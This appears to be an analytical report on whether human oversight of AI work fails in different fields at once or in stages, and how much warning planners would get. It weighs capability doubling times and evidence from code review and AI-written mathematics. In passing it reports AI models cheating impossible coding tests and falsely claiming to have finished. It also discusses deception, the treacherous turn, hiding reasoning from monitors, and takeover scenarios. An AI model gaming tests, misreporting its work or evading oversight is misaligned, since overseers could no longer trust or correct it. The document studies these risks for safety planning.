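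Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this would require the systems, as a group, to jump straight from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated plan. If their ability grew gradually, some would try to deceive people while still bad at it and get caught, or researchers would demonstrate the problem. Shah also doubted that shared algorithms would give systems the same goals, because developers adapt the systems to different tasks with different data.

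Hubinger answered that coordination is enough and no jump is needed. Another participant compared the situation to a mutiny in which support grows gradually, but the captain sees nothing because the mutineers keep quiet until they can win. Shah accepted that a failed attempt to take over the world might never come first, but he still expected smaller deceptions to come to light, as they do among people. He roughly estimated a 90% chance of an incident comparable to a crime, a 60% chance of one with major damage, and a 20% chance of a failed takeover, assuming that progress is gradual and nobody has solved the problem by the time systems could do such damage.

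Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly over definitions. Hubinger counted only real harm from a system in use, while Shah also counted convincing evidence from a laboratory. Shah's case seems stronger for small incidents. The breakout of AI agents described in Katten's briefing shows that alarming incidents can come to light. It doesn't refute Hubinger, though, because Hubinger's argument is about systems that can hide their aims and wait.

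Hubinger's mechanism doesn't apply to oversight failure without deception, because no system is choosing when its mistakes happen. Errors start to get through in each field when its reviewers fall behind. But Shah's condition still matters, because a large enough jump in capability could make AI work too difficult for reviewers to check in most fields at once, even if every system were honest.

### Why a shared limit need not mean a shared date

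Work in different fields doesn't strain the same human limits equally, so oversight won't necessarily fail everywhere at once just because all overseers are human. A lawyer may have to read a whole contract, but a programmer can run tests on code without reading every line, and a mathematician can have software check a formal proof. Experts in different fields also train and divide their work differently. A large engineering team can give each part of a design to a specialist, while one person may have to keep an entire conceptual argument about AI safety in mind.

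The table below shows what this means for expert hours, using invented starting figures. It assumes that oversight fails when checking AI work takes more hours than reviewers have, that the time needed to check each piece stays the same, and that nobody hires more reviewers.

| Domain | Share of expert hours in use now | Time to overload if output doubles every year | Time to overload if output doubles every three months |
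|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80% | 4 months | 1 month |
| Law | 40% | 16 months | 4 months |
| Mathematics | 10% | 40 months | 10 months |

All three domains run into the same limit, but the first and last failures are three years apart in the slower case and nine months apart in the faster one. Differences between domains therefore spread out the failures only if growth is slow enough. A government that needs two years to respond could act on the first failure before the last one in the slower case, but in the faster case the failures would be effectively simultaneous.

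The differences between fields may also shrink. If lawyers, programmers and safety researchers all start using the same AI assistant to check work, they replace their separate methods with one that has the same blind spots everywhere. Their expertise would still differ, but it would help less if they only read the assistant's summary.

On balance, the evidence suggests that failures will be somewhat spread out, because fields differ so much in their checks and in how soon they adopt AI. The failures may well come in clusters, with fields that have automatic tests in one and fields that depend on expert opinion in another. This is a judgement, and a large jump in capability could prove it wrong. Planners most need to know whether any field would fail before the conceptual part of AI safety research, and for similar reasons. Several years of warning from failures in software may be of little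 use if safety research fails together with every other field that depends on expert opinion.

### Observations that should change the estimate

Changes in reviewers' performance should count for more than changes in AI ability, because they measure oversight directly. One new model could change several of the observations below in the same month, and a planner should treat those changes as one piece of evidence.

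| What to watch | Points towards staggered failure | Points towards simultaneous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rates for planted errors | They fall in one field and hold steady in others | They fall in several fields within a few months |
| Reasons for missed errors | They are specific to each field | They are the same everywhere, such as too much text or too little time |
| AI ability, on tests without a low ceiling | The gap between strong and weak fields stays wide | The weakest fields catch up quickly |
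| New model releases | Each one brings large gains in a few fields | One release brings large gains in most fields |
| Known bottlenecks, such as memory | They persist, or developers fix them separately | One fix opens many fields to AI work |
| Expert hours | Some fields have plenty to spare | Most fields are close to their limit |
| Growth in AI output | It is slow compared with the time people need to respond | It doubles several times within that period |
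| AI reviewers | Fields use different ones, whose mistakes rarely overlap | Fields use the same few, or their mistakes increasingly overlap |
| Resistance to persuasive wrong answers | Experts do much better than non-experts in some fields | Experts do little better than non-experts in any field |
| Shorter, slower AI output | It helps reviewers in only a few fields | It helps reviewers everywhere, which suggests a shared cause |

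## How to work out the warning time

A planner with some idea of how far apart the failures will be can turn it into a number of months:

warning time = date the critical domain fails − (date the first domain fails + detection delay)

The detection delay is the time between a failure and somebody noticing it. A warning is useful only if the warning time is longer than the response time.

An organisation that plants errors every six months might plausibly take four months to notice a failure. A failure can come at any point between two rounds, so the next round comes three months later on average, and analysing the results might take another month. In the invented staggered example, people would notice the software failure in May 2027 instead of January, which cuts the warning time from 21 months to 17. In the simultaneous example, oversight of safety research, the critical domain, fails by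 April 2027 at the latest. This happens before people notice the software failure, so the warning time is minus one month at best.

With a 17-month warning, a laboratory that needs a year to repair its review process would have five months to spare. The legislature that needs two years would be seven months late instead of three.

The formula assumes that people will notice the first failure before any other, but they may not. Suppose they take a year to notice the software failure but only three months to notice the mathematics failure, which happens in April 2027. The warning then starts in July 2027 and lasts 15 months. A planner should therefore count from the date when people first notice a failure in any domain.

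The warning time depends only on the gap between the dates. If every failure in the staggered example came two years later, the warning would still be 17 months. This helps because forecasts of AI progress go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) called this prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because a new model was already at about 12 hours. But anyone who misjudges the speed of progress will misjudge the gaps as well as the dates.

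### How faster progress shortens the warning

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and estimates each model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks and found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

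Suppose that oversight fails in each domain once AI systems can complete tasks of a certain length. If that length is k times greater in the critical domain than in the first domain to fail, then

gap = log₂(k) × doubling time

In a hypothetical example, reviewers lose track of AI work in software at tasks of 20 hours and in safety research at tasks of 160 hours. These lengths differ by a factor of 8, which is three doublings, or about 20 months at the pace that Kwa and colleagues found.

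Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at about four months since late 2024 on METR's tasks, and at 4.7 months on AISI's own hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports that the firm Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, also for hacking.

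| Estimate | Doubling time | Gap after three doublings | Warning time with a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, software and research, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 20 months | 16 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| AISI, hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| METR, software and research, since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months | 9 months |
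| AISI on METR's tasks, since late 2024 | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| METR, software and research, since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months | 5 months |

The gap falls by a little more than half from the slowest estimate to the fastest, but the warning time falls by more than two thirds. The detection delay takes up a larger share of the gap as progress speeds up, unless people also learn to notice failures faster.

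These trends track the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, mainly in software, but not the limits of the people who check the work. The factor of 8 therefore remains a guess, even with a precise doubling time.

The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's figures and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's trend since 2023 begins with a version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, so it includes the easier range and may overstate how quickly AI systems will get from 20-hour tasks to 160-hour ones.

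The estimates can change quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time for hacking tasks was eight months, which would have made the gap 24 months. Three months later it estimated 4.7 months, which would make the gap about 14 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above even the faster trend.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If gaps between failures shrank in the same proportion, a 12-month gap would become about six months,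 with a range of four to eight. This conversion is rough because benchmark points are not doublings of task length. The finding also covers only one company, which redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

If AI keeps speeding up its own development, later doublings will be shorter than earlier ones. For example, if the first takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, three doublings take just under 10 months instead of 12.

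Figures from daily work suggest a slower pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they did in March on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length they could handle at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as the trend Kwa and colleagues found.

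But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that at an 80% success rate, the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. A field will probably hand over work only when AI systems succeed most of the time, so Naam's comparison may be more relevant to oversight. If so, the gaps could be longer than most in the table.

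### How shared causes shorten the warning

A planner who is unsure about every date can treat the dates as random. Suppose oversight fails in each of ten domains on a date drawn from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 12 months. These figures are invented too. If the dates are independent, the earliest failure comes on average about 18 months (1.54 standard deviations) before the average date.

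Shared causes, such as one general model that every field adopts, make the dates correlated. If every pair of domains has the same correlation ρ, then

average lead of the first failure = 1.54 × 12 months × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, the lead falls to about six months.

Each domain's date can be treated as the average date plus two shifts. One comes from the shared causes and moves all ten dates by the same amount, and the other belongs to that domain alone. The correlation, ρ, is the shared shift's portion of the total variance. The shared shift can't push the dates apart, so the gaps come only from the domains' own shifts, which account for the remaining 1 − ρ of the variance. Variance is in squared months, so the formula takes the square root to get back to months. At a correlation of 0.9, a tenth of the variance is left, but the gaps are still nearly a third of their size at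 zero correlation.

Moderate correlation therefore does less damage than one might expect.

| Correlation between domains | Lead of the first failure over the average date | Warning time with a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.99 | 2 months | −2 months |

Domains do share causes of oversight failure, but the warning disappears only if those causes outweigh nearly everything that differs between domains. The model may also be too pessimistic, because it gives every domain the same expected failure date. If oversight is likely to fail in software years before it fails in law, for reasons that are already known, correlation doesn't shrink that part of the gap.

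### Why order matters as much as spread

The warning times in the correlation table apply to a critical domain that fails on the average date, but a critical domain could fail much earlier. Suppose that software and AI safety research swap dates in the staggered example, so that oversight of safety research fails in January 2027 and oversight of software fails in October 2028. The dates are as spread out as before, but the warning time is now minus four months, which is worse than the best outcome of the simultaneous example.

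The same model of ten domains shows the effect of each position. The figures are average warning times after a four-month delay.

| Position of the critical domain | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails first | −4 months | −4 months |
| Fails second | 2 months | −2 months |
| Fails third | 7 months | −1 month |
| Fails fifth | 13 months | 1 month |
| Fails last | 33 months | 8 months |

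A critical domain that fails last among tightly bunched domains gets slightly more warning than one that fails third among widely spread domains. If we know nothing about the order, the critical domain has a one in ten chance of failing first, and correlation between the failure dates doesn't change this.

### Whether AI safety research might fail early

Indirect evidence suggests that AI safety research will be near the front of the order. Much of it happens inside the companies that use AI most heavily, so it will probably come to rely on AI work sooner than most fields. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Few law firms or hospitals are likely to be close to that.

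Safety researchers also have to examine each new system before a release date that other people set, so faster development leaves them less time per system. Anthropic employees with access to its strongest internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These informal self-reports are probably too high, but even a much smaller speed-up would strain the people who check the results. The conceptual part of safety research has few objective tests, so its reviewers may reach their limit at shorter tasks than software reviewers do.

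The main reason to expect a later failure is that AI systems are still poor at this kind of work, and people can tell. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks that depend on judgement. AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff can evidently still recognise weak work, but this doesn't show that they would catch a subtle error in a good design.

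More reviewers would also help. OpenAI's documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other teams.

Oversight could fail at very different times in different parts of safety research. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Experimental safety work resembles software, and oversight of it may fail soon after oversight of software. Humans may keep doing conceptual work for longer, but once AI systems produce plausible versions of it, reviewers could quickly lose the ability to check it. The critical domain seems unlikely to fail before software does. It is quite possible, though, that it will be the second or third of the ten domains to fail, which in the model leaves at most seven months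 of warning on average.

### Which inputs matter most

In the base case for the table below, the critical domain's limit is 8 times the first domain's, the doubling time is four months and the detection delay is four months, which gives eight months of warning. The table then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Evidence | Change | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Measured, mainly in software | 89 to 207 days | 5 to 16 months |
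| Ratio between the overseers' limits | Guessed | 2 to 32 | 0 to 16 months |
| Detection delay | Guessed, but an organisation can measure its own | 12 to 2 months | 0 to 10 months |
| Order | Guessed | The critical domain fails first | −4 months |

The doubling time is the most certain of these figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and it changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects both domains equally doesn't change the gap between them, but an error of 2.3 times in only one domain changes it by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at a four-month doubling time.

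The ratio between the overseers' limits is much less certain, partly because task length depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the code's maintainers did. If a planner timed experienced staff in one domain and newcomers in the other, that alone could produce a ratio of 8.

Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between failure dates in different domains. Kwa and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73, but it measures how much different models tend to succeed at the same tasks, so it can't be used as an estimate of ρ.

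How long detection takes depends partly on how certain people want to be. EleutherAI, a research group, modelled a related problem, in which some AI systems work against oversight while people and other AI systems try to catch them. Observed misbehaviour usually rose on the model's paths that ended badly, but every safe path had a dangerous one that looked almost the same. On the typical failing path, a fifth of AI behaviour was uncooperative about 1.4 years after AI had doubled the speed of AI development. On the fastest paths, this took about five months. Waiting a year for conclusive evidence would use up most of the time in the typical case and all of it in the fastest.

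The order in which oversight fails across domains affects the warning time most, because if it fails first in the critical domain, there is no warning, whatever the doubling time or correlation. The order is also the input with the least direct evidence, so a plan that relies on early warning should state where in the order it assumes the critical domain comes.

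## How to learn from the first domains to fail

If oversight fails in another field before it fails in AI safety research, safety researchers can study that failure while they can still judge their own work. This helps them only if lessons from a field like software apply to work that is much harder to check. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra made a general case for learning early. Since then, AI-generated work has strained reviewers in software and mathematics enough to test parts of the idea.

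### The case for practising on weaker systems

Cotra proposed that researchers practise on AI models that already know more than some of their overseers. Her main example was GPT-3, then a leading language model. It had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum. But it had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might imitate one of those strangers instead of giving its best advice. A user who knew less about medicine than the model couldn't easily tell which it had done.

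She wanted researchers to pick fuzzy tasks like this one and develop general methods for getting a model to do its best. Programs play Go better than any person, but it was a poor choice because its rules determine who has won.

If many researchers work on such tasks, they are more likely to encounter serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. They will also have the time and inclination to study those problems properly. Researchers who encounter the same problems later may be rushing out emergency fixes under pressure from competitors.

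Cotra also speculated that if nobody works out how to use models on fuzzy tasks, unused ability could build up until people suddenly learn to use it. Models would then go from nearly useless to extraordinarily useful on many such tasks. She wasn't sure how plausible this was. If it is plausible, early practice would also help keep oversight failures from happening all at once.

### Objections from Hubinger and Yudkowsky

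Cotra showed a draft to Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky was more positive than she had expected, but both had doubts about how much the practice would teach.

Hubinger worried that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would waste effort on engineering specific to medicine. He compared this with research on Go, where researchers learned a lot about AI from general methods but very little from tricks that worked only for Go. He would have preferred researchers to work directly on getting models to answer questions honestly. Cotra agreed that the methods should be general, but feared that a focus on honesty would lead researchers to correct mistakes that people could already spot. Hubinger found this point convincing, though he still expected too much product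 engineering.

Yudkowsky objected that a method might work on a weak model only because the model is weak. Suppose non-experts use the method to supervise a model, and experts then confirm that the results are good. If the model can't yet reason about human psychology in detail, the test doesn't show how the method will perform on a later model that can. Yudkowsky also wanted more work on what models compute internally. He thought it might give people a few warnings, but that competition could make them carry on regardless, and that a capable enough system could hide its reasoning from the tools used to study it.

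The hardest case for Cotra's proposal is the *treacherous turn*, in which a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that it must, then causes a catastrophe once it is free to do so. Cotra conceded that it wasn't designed to catch this, but she argued that small-scale treachery would probably come before the large-scale kind, and that researchers could look for it where it was most likely to appear. She also thought that much of the risk came from more ordinary training failures, which practice could address better.

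AI models have since shown some small-scale dishonesty. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This fits Cotra's prediction, but only for misbehaviour that people can catch, so it is poor evidence about a system that can wait until people can't catch it.

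In a later debate, some safety researchers argued that people can't rehearse the step from AI systems that would fail at a takeover attempt to systems that would succeed. Even if people fix every failure they see before that step, they can't be sure the fixes will hold after it.

Cotra's position is stronger when oversight fails without deception, because honest mistakes also occur when the stakes are low. Hubinger's objection applies with or without deception, because a remedy that works only for software doesn't help a safety researcher.

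### Software

Anthropic and other companies publish figures on how much of their work AI does, but these are of little use for judging how well people check it. The best evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before anyone *merges* them, or adds them to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

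| Measure | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A rough estimate from the growth in volume and the share that nobody reviewed is that about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

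The usual signs of quality hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

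Steady rates of merging and undoing code changes are much weaker evidence against a slow decline in oversight than against a sudden collapse. The merge rate depends on the same reviewers whose judgement is in doubt, and developers undo a bad change only after somebody notices it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 1,000 changes are bad and developers notice and undo 20 of them, or 2% of all changes. Later, 155 of 3,100 changes are bad and they undo 62. The undo rate is still 2%, but the number of bad changes that remain has risen from 10 to 93.

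One result in the study could point to such a decline. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6, but all pull requests by only 1.8. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects, which would be good news, or new ones in AI-written code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they didn't have data from the company's issue-tracking system.

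Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 other organisations that develop AI. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they weighted the analysis by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Comments per line on changes without detectable AI use also fell, to about the rate for AI-written changes. Overloaded reviewers may therefore be giving less attention to all code, including code their colleagues wrote themselves.

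*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI coding agents received more comments on average than those from people, although projects merged the work of all five agents faster. More comments don't necessarily mean more human attention, since automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

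Human oversight of software is clearly under strain, and at this company AI reviewers have replaced part of it. Nobody has established that human oversight has failed, because these studies didn't measure how much bad code reviewers approve. AI review is also a weaker check than automatic testing. A test runs the program and checks the result, while an AI reviewer gives an opinion and may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code.

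### Mathematics

Mathematics has a stronger automatic check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In February 2026, OpenAI tried one of its models on ten research-level problems that called for ordinary written proofs. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company released ten more results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff helped to write the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, and took responsibility for the results' correctness.

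Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript (an invented figure), checking them all would take about 28 years of work.

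OpenAI called the AI-generated math manuscripts it published raw research data. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, based on the company's repository. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were published without full verification.

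OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One argument had a wrong plus or minus sign, and two other manuscripts relied on the same faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

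In late November, Infobae still reported only these three withdrawals. They amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has reported a full check of the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found only seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

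Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, had a better impression of the ones he looked at and thought they cited other people's work more carefully.

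A computer has taken over most of the checking for manuscripts that have a Lean proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* points out that they must also judge the assumptions and the importance of the result. Human oversight of the remaining manuscripts is under severe strain. It hasn't failed, because mathematicians have mostly withheld their approval, and an unread manuscript does much less harm than a wrong one that everybody trusts.

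### Why the lessons may not transfer

Software and mathematics have unusually good automatic checks, which is probably one reason AI has advanced so quickly in them. The first domains where AI work exceeds what humans can review may therefore be those that need human review least. People can learn from these domains how to replace reviewers with tests and formal proofs, but fuzzy tasks have no equivalent substitute.

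A laboratory could even draw the wrong lesson from early domains. It might see that a software company replaced much of its human review with AI review with little change in merge and revert rates, and then do the same in its own safety research. Customers, tests and crashes would probably expose a serious mistake in software eventually, but the first clear evidence of one in safety research might be a catastrophe.

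Bowkis and colleagues explain why safety research lacks such checks. To make a system more capable, researchers can train it, score it on a benchmark and try again, but they can't release it to find out whether it would cause serious harm. Instead, they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system.

Even tasks that look easy to check can require a lot of judgement. An AI agent that searches for bad behaviour in a new model has to decide what behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the model's response. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. If agents also invent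 the measures on which later research tries to improve scores, a flaw in one can affect every study that uses it.

Errors in AI safety research may also be correlated. Copies of the same AI system share training data and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Their human reviewers share biases, and the studies often share methods. As a made-up example, suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrongly reassuring. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if a shared assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong whenever it is, the chance is at least 5%.

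The withdrawn manuscripts are a mild example of correlated error. One sign error affected three results, but people could trace it because two manuscripts openly used a construction that depended on the faulty step. In safety research, the shared assumption may not appear in any of the papers, and it could suddenly become false. Bowkis and colleagues describe a body of research based on the assumption that a model can't interfere with its own training. If the next model can, every conclusion that relied on this assumption fails at once.

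### Where early domains can still help

The automatic checks in software and mathematics cover only part of the work. Tests can't check whether a program will be easy to maintain, and Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting or a proof is readable. Reviewers have to judge these things themselves, as safety researchers do. Anyone seeking lessons for safety research should therefore pay most attention to the parts of an early domain that automatic checks don't cover.

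The checks can also help measure how well people judge without them. Mathematicians could review ordinary written proofs without knowing which had passed or failed a check in Lean, and researchers could count how many wrong proofs the mathematicians accepted. Bowkis and colleagues recommend practising on problems where somebody knows the answer, including completed research too recent for the AI system to have learned about. A remedy that helps people judge several kinds of work, at several levels of expertise, is more likely to help in safety research than one that helps only programmers. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because the remedy might stop working on a more capable system.

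Early domains also show how people and organisations behave when there is too much to check, and that behaviour depends less on the subject matter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers whose load had doubled approved more changes without comment instead of halting work, and the company gave more of the reviewing to AI. Its official target was based on the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the less thorough review. A safety team that has to approve a model before a fixed release date could easily respond the same way. However, this is only one company, and safety researchers may be more cautious because they know what is at stake.

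The mathematicians reacted differently. They didn't work for OpenAI and could refuse to approve anything. On 8 September, the company announced a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, and more than 8,000 mathematicians then signed a statement criticising the announcement as rushed. An independent advisory group formed quickly, and by 29 September it had published recommendations on how AI companies should release results. But a week later, OpenAI, which had consulted the group, published the 722 manuscripts with many of the proofs still unverified. The Association for Human Mathematics then asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. If many of them agree, OpenAI will lose some of the people best able to check its results.

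These two cases suggest that reviewers' independence affects how they respond to overload. Employees may lower their standards to keep up, while outsiders may leave the work unread or stop reviewing. Much AI safety research takes place inside companies, so the software case is probably the better guide to it.

Early domains may also reveal slower damage. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that mathematics students may need to do a type of work themselves before they can check an AI system's version of it. Osano says calculators didn't ruin mathematics teaching because students learned the basics first and a calculator could do only a limited part of the work. AI systems have no such clear limit. Osano leaves open whether people must learn in this order or whether teachers have just always taught that way. Software companies could find out before most other fields by testing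 whether developers who have written little code by hand become worse reviewers. This will take years, so the results will help other fields only if failures are staggered.

### What to record

A domain where oversight fails early can help others only if people keep records that make sense to those working in other domains. The gaps in the software and mathematics cases suggest what those records should contain.

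| What to record | Why other fields need it |
|---|---|
| How people reviewed work before AI arrived | He and colleagues could measure the change because their data began before most of the developers used AI |
| Whether each reviewer read the work, ran tests, wrote comments or only approved it, and how long this took | An approval rate looks the same whether reviewers are careful or have stopped reading |
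| Reviews by people and by AI systems, counted separately | Automated comments can make a project look well supervised |
| Everything the AI system attempted, including failures and rejected work | Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, because successes alone say little about reliability |
| Which piece of work each correction repairs | Without this link, nobody can tell whether more bug fixes mean better maintenance or worse code |
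| The assumptions, tools and earlier results that each piece depends on | When one of them turns out to be wrong, people can find everything else it affects |
| Who found each missed error, how long it took and which checks the work had already passed | This reveals which checks failed and how long a detection delay to expect |
| Every remedy that people tried, with its cost, its start date and its effect | Other fields can avoid the failures and estimate their own response time |

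Explaining why reviewers missed each error takes particular care, because the explanation should be useful in other fields. "Wrong sign in the second lemma" helps a mathematician but not a lawyer, while both can use "the reviewer trusted an earlier result without checking it" or "there were 40 pages to read in an hour". It also helps to distinguish errors that reviewers never looked at from those they read but failed to recognise. More reviewers or a slower flow of work might catch the first kind. An error that a careful expert reads and still accepts is a much more serious warning for fields that depend on expert opinion.

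Fields that still have reliable oversight should start keeping these records now, because once reviewers have fallen behind, nobody can measure how carefully they used to read.

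## How to turn one domain's failure into evidence for policy

Careful records let researchers in other fields learn from an early failure, but few legislators will read them. Before legislators act on a failure in software, they need to see why it matters for fields where nothing has visibly gone wrong, such as AI safety research.

### What policymakers need from an early failure

The case for a new rule needs a documented event, its cause, a reason to expect the same thing elsewhere, and a remedy ready to adopt. Much of this is missing at the software company that He and colleagues studied, even though the records are good.

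The records show that people reviewed less of the code, but not how many bad changes they approved, so there is no documented failure. A planted-error test could provide evidence of one, and so could an expensive outage that engineers trace to a change a colleague had approved.

The likely cause is that each reviewer had about twice as much to check. To convince a sceptic, the company would have to rule out other explanations, such as reviewers skipping only low-risk changes. If overload is the cause, it is also a reason to expect trouble elsewhere, and anyone can check for it by counting how many papers each member of a safety team has to approve. Legislators could not draw conclusions about other fields from a cause specific to programming.

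The remedy might be a limit on how much each person reviews, or a requirement to run planted-error tests and publish the results. Somebody has to draft it and try it out before the failure, because a crisis favours whichever plan is ready, even a bad one. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that opposes building superintelligent AI, gives an example. After the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do.

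### Eight criteria for a warning shot

A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. In 2026, researchers in AI governance proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to an effective response. They applied most of them to pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, and thought it quite plausible that no warning shot would produce an adequate response.

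They didn't consider oversight failure. The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions and from what has happened in software.

| Criterion | Gradual failure in one field | Failure in most fields at once |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: it could plausibly happen | Yes, since software reviewers are already under strain | Uncertain |
| Timely: people can still prevent the worst | Yes, if the critical domain fails much later | No |
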